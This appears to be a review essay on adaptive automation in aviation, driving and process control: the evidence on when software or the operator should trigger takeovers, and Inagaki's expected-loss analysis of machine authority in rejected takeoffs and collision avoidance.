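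The system used video of the face, heart signals, breathing and arm movements to estimate the probability of seven states. It added up the probabilities of the four adverse states, which were fatigue, frustration, stress and sadness. If the total stayed above a threshold for one second, and enough time had passed since the previous takeover, the software took control of the arm. It returned control when the movement was complete, when something went wrong, or when the operator stopped it, but not in response to signs that the operator had calmed down.

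Thirty people took part, ten in each of three groups. One group worked manually, the second got assistance triggered by the geometry of the task, and the third got it based on their estimated state. The two assisted groups had the same motion planning and handover procedure and differed only in the rule for starting the assistance. Participants later reviewed recordings of themselves and labelled their state at marked moments.

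| Measure | Manual | Geometry trigger | State trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moments labelled "productive" | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Moments labelled "adverse" | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Average share of the test-tube job completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |
| Mental workload in the test-tube job, out of 10 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

Liang and colleagues emphasise that the state trigger increased productive states by up to 39.7% compared with manual work. Compared with the geometry trigger, the increase was about 11%, and participants with the state trigger labelled slightly more moments as adverse. In the hardest job, they completed less than either of the other groups. But they reported the strongest sense of control, at 7.4 out of 10, against 6.5 with the geometry trigger and 5.8 for manual work, so the takeovers don't seem to have made them feel overruled.

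The software identified the operator's exact state correctly only 26% of the time. The trigger only has to distinguish adverse states from all others, which may be easier. Even so, such low accuracy makes it doubtful that well-timed help produced the increase in productive states. People with the state trigger might have received more help, or help at calmer moments, or the groups might have differed from the start. A fourth, yoked group, given help on the same schedules as the state-trigger group regardless of their own state, would have shown whether reading the operator's state contributed anything.

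### When control switches too often

A trigger that works well at any single moment can still work badly over several minutes. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*, describe a scenario in which a system detects that a pilot is overloaded and takes over a task. The automation is so capable that the situation stabilises almost at once, and the system gives the task back. The effort of resuming it pushes the pilot's workload over the threshold, and the system takes the task again. Control could keep switching back and forth when the pilot needs to concentrate, and the pilot might well turn the whole system off.

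Six pilots, with an average of about 3,700 flying hours, took part in a simulator test of how well people cope with short cycles of manual and automated control. A tracking task switched between the pilot and the automation on a fixed schedule, every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The pilots managed fuel and monitored lights and gauges by hand throughout. Each pilot flew nine five-minute sessions, one for every combination of the three cycle lengths and three levels of tracking difficulty.

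The pilots tracked better on the 15-second cycle than on the 60-second cycle, perhaps because the shorter cycle limited each spell of manual tracking to 15 seconds. When Scallen and colleagues looked only at the first 15 seconds after each handback, cycle length made no significant difference to tracking. They nevertheless concluded that very short cycles disrupt people who have several tasks. Their data support this only weakly, because cycle length had no significant effect on fuel management or monitoring over whole sessions.

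A later experiment by Hadley and others, which Prinzel and colleagues summarise, found a clearer drawback. Nine people did a tracking task on the same three cycles while listening for occasional high tones. They tracked best on the 15-second cycle but rated their workload significantly higher. Their brains also responded to the tones more weakly and slowly just after each switch on this cycle than on the longer ones, which suggests that they had less attention to spare. For someone who is already overloaded, the extra effort is likely to outweigh the better tracking.

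*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) likewise identifies the drawbacks of handover as the reason cycling is a problematic long-term strategy. Those drawbacks are relevant to the successful experiments too. Under negative feedback, the loop in the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues switched control about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds. A student with a joystick can put up with that, but a pilot who has to check height, speed and heading before taking back an aircraft would spend much of each cycle working out what was happening.

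Designers can slow the switching by setting separate thresholds for a takeover and a handback. For example, the software might take a task when estimated workload passes 80 on a scale of 100 but return it only when the estimate drops below 50, so that small fluctuations around 80 don't cause repeated switching. Designers can also require a minimum interval between takeovers, as Liang and colleagues did. With either method, operators sometimes have to wait for help or for the return of a task they are ready to resume. Even a slower system may not settle quickly. In a second experiment, Lagu monitored the level of automation and found no strong evidence that it stabilised within 30 minutes.

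### The combined evidence

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined the results of 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 in a meta-analysis. Each study compared automation that changed during the task with fixed automation or manual work. Johnson expressed the effects as Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.35 means the average person with changing automation does better than about 64% of people without it.

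| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Share of the comparison group that the average person would outdo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Workload (positive means lower) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |

The effect on workload is the largest, and nearly all the studies that measured it found lower ratings. Performance improved in only about half the studies. Where it didn't, usually either the fixed automation already handled the task well or the designers had tuned the switching poorly. The safety figure needs more caution because its interval almost reaches zero and because laboratory studies seldom observe accidents, so researchers instead measured outcomes such as awareness of the situation and recovery from failures.

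Johnson also ranked state-based triggers as giving the strongest gains, followed by event-based triggers, with performance-based triggers giving the smallest and least consistent gains. One suggested reason is that a performance trigger can feel like a reprimand. An operator who makes a small error may be about to correct it when the software steps in, and may then worry after every slip about losing the task. A state-based trigger can act before the operator makes an error.

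The ranking is plausible but weaker evidence than the averages. Johnson gives no effect sizes for the individual triggers and does not list the 35 studies, so readers can't check how many used each trigger or how much the results overlapped. Studies with different triggers also tend to differ in their tasks, participants and equipment. If researchers mostly tried body signals on demanding jobs, where there was more to gain, those signals would rank higher even if they were no better as triggers. Lagu's experiment compared two triggers on the same job and found no general advantage for heart rate.

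A comparison with fixed automation or manual work doesn't test timing the way a comparison with a yoked or random schedule does, so part of the 0.35 average could come from intermittent help itself, regardless of what triggers it.

The meta-analysis also gives little evidence about who should decide, because Johnson included both studies in which the system started the change and studies in which the operator did. For example, if the two kinds of study carried equal weight, performance effects of 0.20 when the system started the change and 0.50 when the operator did would average 0.35, and so would the reverse.

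## Do people under stress call for automation at the right time?

Rouse thought overloaded people would have too little attention left to ask for help. Researchers can test this by giving some people a button that starts the automation and comparing them with people whose automation starts by itself. Experimenters can't observe the right moment to press the button, so they look for indirect signs, such as whether people with the button do better work and whether they press it more when the task gets harder.

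### What ten seconds of help cost

Bailey and colleagues ran two experiments with the same tasks, one in which EEG readings switched control and one in which a button did. Each began with 40 students, but the researchers dropped four students from each because they could not manage the tasks. Over three 15-minute trials, the students watched four gauges for faults that the automation had failed to correct, kept two fuel tanks near 2,500 gallons by turning pumps on and off, and used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a target. The computer could take over only the joystick task. After each trial, the experimenters tested situation awareness by asking the students what some of the other instruments on the screen had shown.

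In the EEG experiment, the engagement index switched the joystick task between student and computer for half of the students. Each of the others was yoked to one of these students and got the same switches. In the button experiment, half of the students could press the space bar to give the joystick task to the computer for 10 seconds. The experimenters told them to do this as often as they needed to perform at their best. Their yoked partners got the same periods of automation without asking for them.

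| Average result | EEG switching | Yoked to EEG | Button | Yoked to button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel-management error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Gauge faults detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Instrument readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

The EEG group did not differ significantly from its yoked partners on any measure in the table. This is disappointing given that students in the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues tracked better when their own EEG did the switching. The one apparent benefit of EEG switching was for students whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency about automation. They recalled fewer readings than other students when yoked, but about as many when their own EEG controlled the task. This comparison splits 36 students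 into groups of about nine, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Students with the button made 43% more fuel-management error than their yoked partners and rated their workload 13 points higher, both statistically significant differences. Bailey and colleagues conclude that asking for help is itself a task. A student with the button had to keep checking the tracking and judge whether it was bad enough to press the button, which left less attention for managing the fuel.

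Both groups got the same amount of help, but the yoked partners got it at times unrelated to their own needs, which should have put them at a disadvantage. If the students with the button chose good moments, the benefit was too small to make up for the burden of choosing them.

The design can't show whether students with the button picked good moments, because they differed from their yoked partners both in having to choose and in when the help came. There was also no group without automation, so the button may have been better than no automation. Part of the gap in fuel management arose because the yoked partners did unusually well, with less error than either group in the EEG experiment.

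The 10-second limit is a bigger problem for applying the result to a cockpit. Bailey and colleagues chose it because it was the average length of an automated period in the EEG experiment. It is awkward for a person because the student has barely turned to the fuel pumps when the joystick task returns and they must decide whether to ask for help again. An ordinary autopilot stays on until the pilot turns it off, so one decision can provide an hour of help. The researchers acknowledge that longer periods, or periods the operator could end at will, might have worked better.

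Most students used the automation only about 7% of the time, or roughly 19 presses in 45 minutes, though a few used it up to 40% of the time. Bailey and colleagues connect this reluctance with Lee and Moray's earlier finding that operators strongly prefer to keep manual control.

The students who pressed the button most also tracked worst and reported the highest workload. The researchers take this as further evidence that pressing it was a distraction. But the same pattern would appear if students pressed the button because they were tracking badly and needed help. The analysis also seems to treat three trials from each of 18 students as 54 independent observations, which would make the relationship look more certain than it is.

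Between the EEG and button groups, only workload differed significantly, and it was about 20% lower with EEG switching. The groups were different students in separate experiments, and the researchers didn't match the amount of automation they received. Still, the two yoked groups gave similar workload ratings, which suggests that the experiments were comparable. Using the button probably added to people's workload, but there is no good evidence that they performed worse with it than with the EEG trigger.

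### Choosing under noise

Bailey and colleagues kept their students busy but did not otherwise stress them. Two experiments from another research group added noise. In both, people trained for three or four hours and then spent four hours running a simulated, highly automated process plant, partly in quiet and partly in noise.

In the earlier experiment, all 60 participants set the level of automation themselves. Some chose freely, some received prompts to choose, and some had to choose (called "forced choice", although they still picked the level). All three arrangements reduced the harm from noise, partly because people picked higher levels of automation when it was noisy. This is the most direct evidence available that people under stress ask for more help.

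Forced choice had a marginal advantage over the other two, possibly because it removes part of the burden found in the button experiment. Someone who knows the question will come up doesn't have to keep wondering whether to raise it.

The later experiment, with 36 people, compared automation that participants controlled themselves with automation triggered by events or by their performance. None of the three produced clearly better performance, but with about a dozen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. People who controlled the automation themselves managed the plant more actively and reported more self-confidence. Those with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups, which fits Johnson's suggestion that such a trigger can feel like a reprimand.

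Choosing made the students with the space bar feel overloaded, but it did not have that effect on the plant operators. The jobs differed in many ways, but notably, a plant operator who selects a higher level of automation keeps it for a while, whereas the students had to ask again every 10 seconds.

### Sudden demands and tired people

People have time to adjust to noise that lasts for much of a session, but they may have less time when demands arrive suddenly. Inagaki describes a 1994 experiment by Harris, Goernert and others that compared switching by the person with switching by the computer. Leaving it to the person tended to be less beneficial when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly.

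Inagaki reports that in a 1993 experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, people who had become tired were less likely to engage the automation even when they were supposed to. But Bailey and colleagues, citing a 1993 paper by the same three researchers, write that it found few effects, and that the researchers thought differences in how people used automation had masked any pattern. If both accounts describe the same experiment, the finding about tiredness is less certain than Inagaki suggests.

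Tired drivers may also call for automation that does not give them the help they need. Monotonous driving can cause "passive fatigue", a loss of alertness from having too little to do. Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, note that compulsory full automation has this effect, and they tested automation that drivers started themselves. The related study *individual differences and automation choice simulated driving* compared drivers with and without optional automation on a 35-minute drive and found that having the option did not protect them from fatigue. Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2010), in *Simulator Methodologies for Investigating Fatigue and Stress in the Automated Vehicle*, likewise concluded that voluntary control does not seem to prevent fatigue.

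In one of this group's experiments, drivers could turn on full automation for five minutes at a time. The 44 who used it became more distressed over the drive than the 49 who did not. The automation may have caused the distress, or drivers who were already having a bad drive may have been more likely to use it. Either way, a drowsy driver who hands over the steering has even less to do to keep them awake.

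### Do people ask for more help when the task gets harder?

*Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* tested this with 29 people in a driving simulator. Each drove the same route of about eight minutes six times and could switch adaptive cruise control on or off at will. On half the drives, a voice asked them to add two-digit numbers, such as 83 and 42. Traffic ranged from light to heavy with roadworks. People used the cruise control less in more complex traffic, but the sums had no significant effect on how much they used it.

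These drivers left the simulated cruise control off when they seemed to need help most, but its design makes that choice look sensible. Pressing the brake neither switched the system off nor slowed the car, so the driver had to find a button. The system also did not adjust to the lower speed limit at the roadworks. Many careful drivers would leave such a system off in heavy traffic. Someone who can add 83 and 42 while driving may also not need any help. The experiment therefore shows that extra mental load doesn't by itself make people turn on automation, but it doesn't show that these drivers were wrong to leave it off.

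Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, found a similar pattern in a laboratory task. Seventeen students kept the water in two reservoirs within limits while also resetting gauges and responding to a coloured bar. The computer could take over the gauges. When the students' performance determined when it did so, automation use rose with the difficulty of the reservoir task, from an average of 33 screen updates per session at the easiest level to 50 at the hardest. When the students decided, they used automation for about 19 updates on average, and their use did not vary significantly with difficulty.

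The scoring gave the students a reason to keep manual control. They earned points for gauges they reset by hand and none for gauges the computer reset, and the instructions pointed this out. When they chose when to hand over, they scored 1,714 points, compared with 1,367 under the performance trigger that used automation most. Montgomery then recalculated the scores with credit for the computer's resets, and the totals were almost identical (1,872 and 1,869). So the students were responding to incentives at least as much as to workload. Working pilots have incentives too. A pilot who expects colleagues to see a call for help as weakness may delay it for reasons unrelated to the state of the flight.

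Because the students kept the gauges, they reset only 86% of the critical ones, compared with 95% under that same trigger. But they were much less confused about who was doing what. Montgomery counted how often the students responded to gauges that the computer was already handling. They did so on 1.4% of automated updates when they controlled the switching. When the computer started the automation, they did so on about 6% if they ended it themselves and about 9% if the computer ended it too.

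### How practice changes the comparison

People may get better at deciding when to ask for automation. In *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation* (1995), Harris, Hancock and colleagues gave people a tracking task alongside fuel management and monitoring. Participants with seven hours of training switched between manual and automatic tracking when they had the option, and they performed better in those periods than when they had only manual or only automatic control. The students with the space bar managed resources less efficiently, but Inagaki reports that Hancock, Arthur and Caird found in 1991 that people managed resources more efficiently when they controlled the automation.

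Those students had 20 minutes of practice. After seven hours of practice, pressing the button may become a habit that takes little thought, although the experiments differ in other ways. Harris and colleagues also compared optional automation only with control that never changed, so their participants may have benefited simply from alternating between the two modes.

Practice can also improve results when body signals activate the automation. In Christensen and Estepp (2013), *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance*, participants controlled several simulated drones on three days within a week. The same aids came on in response to body signals, at the operator's command, or not at all. The share of targets that operators successfully engaged did not differ significantly between the three conditions on the first two days, but on the third day it was highest when body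 signals activated the aids.

This is the best evidence here against the button, because both kinds of switching controlled the same aids. Results from the first two days are weak evidence about who should decide, since operators did about as well with no aid as with either kind of switching. By the third day, the software and the operator had had time to adapt to each other, while the manual control had not changed. An airline would get the same advantage only if it could keep the software calibrated to each pilot.

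### When the system suggests and the person decides

A designer can also let software detect when the operator needs help and leave the decision to the operator. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, people performed significantly better during automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. In four 10-minute sessions, the aviators tracked a target, managed fuel, monitored lights and answered radio calls. The software estimated their workload from a model of their tasks, without sensors. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software either turned a switch red to suggest automating a task or took over the task. The researchers also varied whether a panel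 showed the estimate and the thresholds.

The researchers paused the sessions to ask the aviators questions. On those that tested understanding of the situation, the aviators scored about 84% when the system made suggestions and 64% when it took tasks by itself. With suggestions, they also did better at the radio task and spent less time watching the fuel while the computer managed it. The researchers took this reduced monitoring as a sign of trust, although the aviators' questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly. Having to answer the suggestions did not significantly raise overall workload.

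There are two reasons to be careful with these results. One of the questions about understanding was which tasks the computer had recently performed. This is useful for a pilot to know, but people remember it more easily if they turned on the automation themselves. Also, when the system imposed automation, the aviators could neither refuse it nor take a task back, so the experiment compared having the final say with having no say. A takeover that the pilot could cancel might have done better.

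### The case for letting people choose

The results from Bailey's students suggest that asking for help uses attention that an overloaded person can't spare. The results from the noise experiments and the aviators suggest that people who make the decision stay more active and understand more of what is going on. Both can be true, because the attention that asking takes depends on how often a person has to ask and how well they have learned to do it. The students with the space bar had little practice and got only 10 seconds for each request, so asking took nearly as much of their attention as it could.

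Adaptable automation therefore seems to work best where demands build up slowly and a single decision to hand over work has a lasting benefit. A controller who sees heavy traffic coming in half an hour can hand over routine work before getting into difficulty. Adaptable automation is also easier to build because it doesn't have to detect overload, which means it can't take a task from someone because of a false alarm. Its main drawback is that the person has to decide when to hand over, and Johnson notes that this extra decision can cancel out the reduction in workload.

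The advantages of adaptable automation are limited even in calm conditions. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, had people run a simulated chemical plant at several levels of automation. At an intermediate level, the computer proposed actions and the person selected one. With adaptable automation, people could delegate any of four main tasks to the computer. This gave better results in normal running, but people were no more aware of the situation and no better at handling faults. Letting people choose which tasks to automate evidently doesn't guarantee that they will notice when the automation fails.

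In the noise experiment, people who chose for themselves felt more confident but didn't perform clearly better. Although confidence helps people who are coping, it could lead those who aren't to keep control for too long.

Noise is unpleasant and makes it harder to concentrate, so it is a reasonable substitute for some work stress, such as that of a loud engine room near the end of a long shift. But it doesn't reproduce fear well. The participants knew that the noise was part of an experiment and that nothing would happen to them if the simulated plant failed. A pilot with smoke in the cockpit can't assume they are safe, and may focus so closely on the smoke that they never think of the autopilot.

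Over a four-hour session, people have time to notice that their work is slipping and choose more automation, but an engine failure on takeoff leaves only a second or two. The 1994 experiment on abrupt changes in workload comes closer to such an emergency. Its results favour letting the computer decide, though its participants, too, were under pressure but not in danger.

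## Should the machine decide when there is no time for a human to?

When an engine fails late in the takeoff run, the pilot has to stop or fly, with no time to ask for help or consider an offer of it. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) used a probability model that allowed for operators who distrust a warning or misread the situation, and concluded that insisting on human control in every case is unwise. Inagaki then applied the same approach to takeoffs to find when authority should move to the machine.

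### The rejected takeoff

Before takeoff, the crew calculates a decision speed called V1. It is roughly the highest speed at which the pilot can start braking and still stop on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine, continue the takeoff, and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway. The standard rule is therefore to stop if an engine fails below V1 and to continue if the aircraft has already passed V1.

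The rule is simple but hard to apply. Inagaki explains that the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce much the same symptoms as a failed engine. In a paper for Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), Inagaki reports that pilots reject about one takeoff in 3,000 and that about one rejection in 1,000 ends in an overrun, which works out to one overrun in three million takeoffs. In 58% of the overruns, the pilot had rejected the takeoff above V1. Pilots evidently sometimes stop too late, though these figures leave out any accidents in which a pilot wrongly continued.

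The model allows for several kinds of error. The alarm may be false. The pilot needs time to respond, and may mistake a true alarm for a false one or the reverse. The pilot may also hesitate, unable to tell whether the alarm is true. When unsure, a "trustful" pilot assumes the engine has failed, while a "distrustful" one assumes it is working and so leans towards continuing. Some wrong or late decisions do more harm than others. Braking for a false alarm at low speed may only delay the flight, while braking too late can wreck the aircraft.

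Inagaki compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when an automated system does. Expected loss is the average loss per alarm, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

| When the alarm sounds | Whose expected loss is lower | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot's, or at worst they are equal | The pilot |
| Closer to V1 | Either, depending on the situation | Depends on the situation |
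| Almost at V1, when only the automation could start braking in time | Either, depending on the situation | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when neither could start braking in time | The automation's | The automation |

Far below V1, the pilot probably does better because there is time to recognise a false alarm. In the last row, the alarm sounds just before V1. A pilot who applies the rule to the moment it sounds will brake, but by the time the brakes take hold the aircraft is going too fast to stop. The automation avoids this mistake by continuing the takeoff. It never aborts one in this case because, as Inagaki remarks, no pilot would accept a machine that rejects a takeoff while the pilot is trying to continue. The machine's authority here is therefore limited to preventing a late stop.

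The automation's advantage also depends on the chance that the pilot hesitates or misjudges. A pilot who always recognised that it was too late to stop would do just as well. Given the assumptions, the mathematics proves that neither the pilot nor the automation should always decide. To work out the speed at which authority should change hands in a particular aircraft, a designer would also need measured error rates, delays and losses.

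### Better displays and a simulated plant

If pilots go wrong because they misread the alarm, a clearer alarm might remove the need for machine authority. Whether an "Engine failure" warning means stop or continue depends on the aircraft's speed, and the pilot has to work out which. Inagaki argued that conventional warnings were ineffective against these accidents and proposed a display that would show "Go" or "Abort" instead. In the model, a "Go" message makes the pilot as good as the automation when it is too late to stop, but it doesn't settle who should decide when only the automation could still brake in time.

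Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested the idea and found that the "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than the "Engine Failure" caution. They also pointed out that such advice soon goes out of date. An airliner at 160 miles an hour covers about 70 metres a second, so a correct "Abort" message can be wrong by the time the pilot has read it. According to Inagaki, even with the better display, people's decisions were less accurate than those made by trading authority with the automation.

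Inagaki also describes, in Scerbo and Mouloua, an experiment with Moray and Itoh that tested machine authority in a simulated heating plant. Thirty students ran the plant, where pipes could leak or break. In one mode, the computer gave warnings and suggestions but did nothing without a command. In the other, it could send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. Its messages, which could confuse a leak with a break, were right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group.

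Far more accidents happened when the computer had to wait for a command. With severe faults, the plant also lost less water when the computer could act without one, whether or not its messages were reliable. With small faults, people did better, especially if the messages were reliable. Inagaki concluded from the pattern of false shutdowns that people should stay in control where the aim is to avoid such shutdowns. So the case for machine authority was strongest where a fault was serious and delay was harmful, much as in the takeoff model.

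The experiment also suggested an addition to Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (2005), Inagaki places a level 6.5 between the time-limited veto of level 6 and the unannounced action of level 7. At this level, the computer announces what it is about to do, to prevent surprise, and then does it without allowing a veto. A half-second veto would give the pilot only a formal say, so level 6.5 at least describes more accurately who decides.

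However, removing the veto does not always save time. Inagaki reports a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power station, in which level 6, which keeps the veto, gave the shortest expected completion time and level 7, which removes it, gave the lowest workload. That procedure has seven steps, each with several parts, so an operator has much more opportunity to use a veto than a pilot at V1.

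### The driver who does not brake

Drivers can have less time to react than pilots, and most have less training. Inagaki notes that an airliner's collision-avoidance system gives its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest to each other, while a car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) analysed whether a car's computer should warn the driver when time is this short or act by itself.

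In their main example, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does not respond. The computer first judges whether the situation is dangerous and, if so, checks whether the driver is braking. It can make a mistake at either step. If the steps fail independently, the chance that a warning prevents the accident is

chance of recognising the danger × chance of recognising that the driver is not braking × chance that the driver responds to the warning

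Automatic braking removes the last factor, the chance that the driver responds in time. If the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, and drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings, warnings would prevent about 66% of the accidents and automatic braking about 94%. Whatever the figures, automatic braking can't do worse than warnings on this measure, because the driver's chance of responding can't exceed 100%.

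A false alarm is equally likely whether the computer warns the driver or brakes by itself. A needless warning annoys the driver and weakens trust in later ones, while needless emergency braking could cause a rear-end collision. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data, but waiting harms a warning system more because the driver needs some of the remaining time to react.

Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer, or ignore the driver's steering for a while. Ignoring the steering prevents the most accidents, but if the computer intervenes by mistake, it blocks a safe lane change. With a stiffer wheel, the driver can still change lanes by steering harder. An intention to change lanes is also harder to detect than braking,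 which the computer can detect from the pedal, because the computer has to infer it from signs such as repeated glances at the side mirror.

In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept a computer that blocked their steering, even though blocking prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but dislike being stopped from doing what they want. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so acceptance on real roads could be lower. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray also warn in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999) that people may not accept machine authority even where safety requires it.

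### Working out the expected loss

Inagaki and Sheridan call machine-initiated takeovers indispensable for preventing such accidents, but they put no figures on the harm from false alarms. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, had already proposed a way to account for that harm. The designer estimates how often the human and the machine would each miss a real failure or respond to a false one, how common real failures are, and how much loss each outcome would cause. The designer then assigns the task to whichever has the lower expected loss.

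Take an illustrative alarm that is right 80% of the time. Missing a real danger costs 100 units, and a needless intervention costs 20. One option is a machine that acts on every alarm. It never misses a real danger, but it intervenes needlessly whenever the alarm is false. Another is a human with plenty of time, who misses 2% of real dangers and intervenes in 10% of false alarms. If the same human has to rush, these figures rise to 20% and 30%. The expected losses per alarm are:

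- machine: 0.2 × 20 = 4
- unhurried human: 0.8 × 0.02 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.6 + 0.4 = 2
- rushed human: 0.8 × 0.20 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.30 × 20 = 16 + 1.2 = 17.2

The human's average loss is half the machine's when there is time to think, but more than four times as high as the machine's when there isn't. If half of all alarms leave enough time, giving those to the human and the rest to the machine produces an average loss of 3, compared with 4 if the machine handles every alarm and 9.6 if the human does. This is a simple example of Inagaki's result.

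The answer changes with the costs and with how often the alarm is right.

| Figures used | Machine | Unhurried human | Rushed human |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 2 | 17.2 |
| A needless intervention costs 150 | 30 | 4.6 | 25 |
| The alarm is right 95% of the time | 1 | 2 | 19.3 |
| The alarm is right 32% of the time | 13.6 | 2 | 10.5 |

With the other figures unchanged, the rushed human does better than the machine if the harm from a needless intervention is above about 114, which is more than the harm from missing a real danger, or if the alarm is right less than about 41% of the time. The 32% in the last row is the share of alarms that were true for the overload detector that was right nine times out of ten. Acting on every alarm from a source that unreliable would be worse than relying on a rushed human. If the alarm is right more than 90% of the time, the machine does better than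 even the unhurried human, so lack of time is no longer the reason for preferring it.

### What the system needs to know about the person

The error rates in this calculation are averages, which a designer could obtain from simulator sessions with many pilots years before the flight. During the takeoff, the system needs only to detect an alarm and calculate the time left from the aircraft's speed and V1. The argument therefore supports a rule, set in advance from average performance, that transfers authority to the machine when time runs short. It does not show that the machine should estimate, at the moment of decision, how likely this particular pilot is to make a mistake.

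Such an estimate is useful only if it could change who decides. With the original figures, a rushed pilot who misses 10% of real dangers, half the average rate, still has an expected loss of 9.2, compared with 4 for the machine. The pilot would have to miss fewer than 3.5% to do better than the machine. If hardly any rushed pilots are that good, measuring an individual pilot only adds a chance of error. Individual differences could matter more in the middle zone, where human and machine are closely matched, but an engagement index that takes 20 seconds to register a change is too slow for a two-second decision.

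The hesitation in Inagaki's takeoff model is likewise a known tendency of pilots, so nobody has to detect it in the pilot who is flying. Automatic braking does monitor the driver, but only to detect whether they are pressing the pedal. The lane-change system has to infer what the driver intends, so it is more likely to be wrong.

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) describes a method that can also help designers of human-centred cyber-physical systems (HCPS) work out such rules. The method starts from a psychological simulation of a driver and reduces the simulated behaviour to a small set of states. It then treats driving as a game in which the automation must avoid every unsafe state, whatever the modelled driver does. If no strategy achieves this, the designers refine the driver model or change what the automation can do.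 The resulting safety guarantee covers only drivers who behave like the model.

### Situations that nobody modelled

On 8 March 2017, an MD-83 airliner reached its V1 of 158 miles an hour about 5,000 feet along a 7,500-foot runway at Ypsilanti, Michigan. Seconds later, the captain tried to raise the nose, but it did not rise. Gusts had jammed part of the tail while the aircraft was parked, and the crew's checks could not detect this. The captain called "abort", although the aircraft had passed V1. It left the runway at about 115 miles an hour, crossed 950 feet of safety area, hit a fence and stopped beyond a road, according to *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (2019), a press release from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

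The NTSB's *Rejected takeoff and runway excursion at Willow Run Airport, Ypsilanti, Michigan* calls the captain's decision "timely and appropriate" and credits the check airman, the supervising pilot, with following procedure once the captain called for the stop. Flight Safety Australia's *At the sharp end* quotes the board's view that the results "could have been catastrophic" if the check airman had taken control at that point. A machine with authority to prevent any stop after V1 might have taken control then.

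One reply is to keep the machine's authority narrow. Inagaki's model concerns engine alarms, and the fault at Ypsilanti was in the tail, so a system that prevented late stops only after an engine alarm would have left the captain free to brake. Another is that a rare failure of the rule must be weighed against the more common mistakes it prevents. Suppose that in one alarm in 100 the machine's action causes a disaster with a loss of 1,000, which a human would always have avoided. That adds 10 to the machine's expected loss, making it 14, still less than the rushed human's 17.2. At two alarms in 100, the human does better. But nobody can measure how often unforeseen situations occur, so a designer should want the machine's expected loss to be well below the human's before relying on this calculation.

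### When the machine fails

The machine in the example acts on every alarm, which no real machine does. If it missed 5% of real dangers because of faulty hardware, software or data, its expected loss would rise from 4 to 8, which is still less than half the rushed human's. The two losses would be equal if the machine missed about 16.5%. Ordinary unreliability therefore weakens the case for letting the machine decide in an emergency but does not overturn it.

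The machine may also change the human's error rate. Inagaki describes an experiment in which 20 students drove with adaptive cruise control in a simulation. When the car ahead braked too hard for the system to cope, an alert told them to brake. After seven trials with correct alerts, the alert failed to appear, and the students were significantly slower to respond because they had come to rely on it. The experiment tested alerts, not takeovers, but a pilot who expects the computer to handle late engine failures might become slower in the same way. Error rates measured before the machine is introduced may therefore overstate how good a backup the human will be.

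### Who is responsible for the result?

Billings based the pilot's authority on the pilot's responsibility for the flight. A machine that takes the authority seems to leave the responsibility with the pilot. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett insists that "the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". She objects to designs in which the automation operates freely while people have to watch for subtle problems and step in instantly, often in situations they rarely practise. Road law has taken a similar view of drivers. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, in the version that Inagaki and Sheridan quote, requires them to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances".

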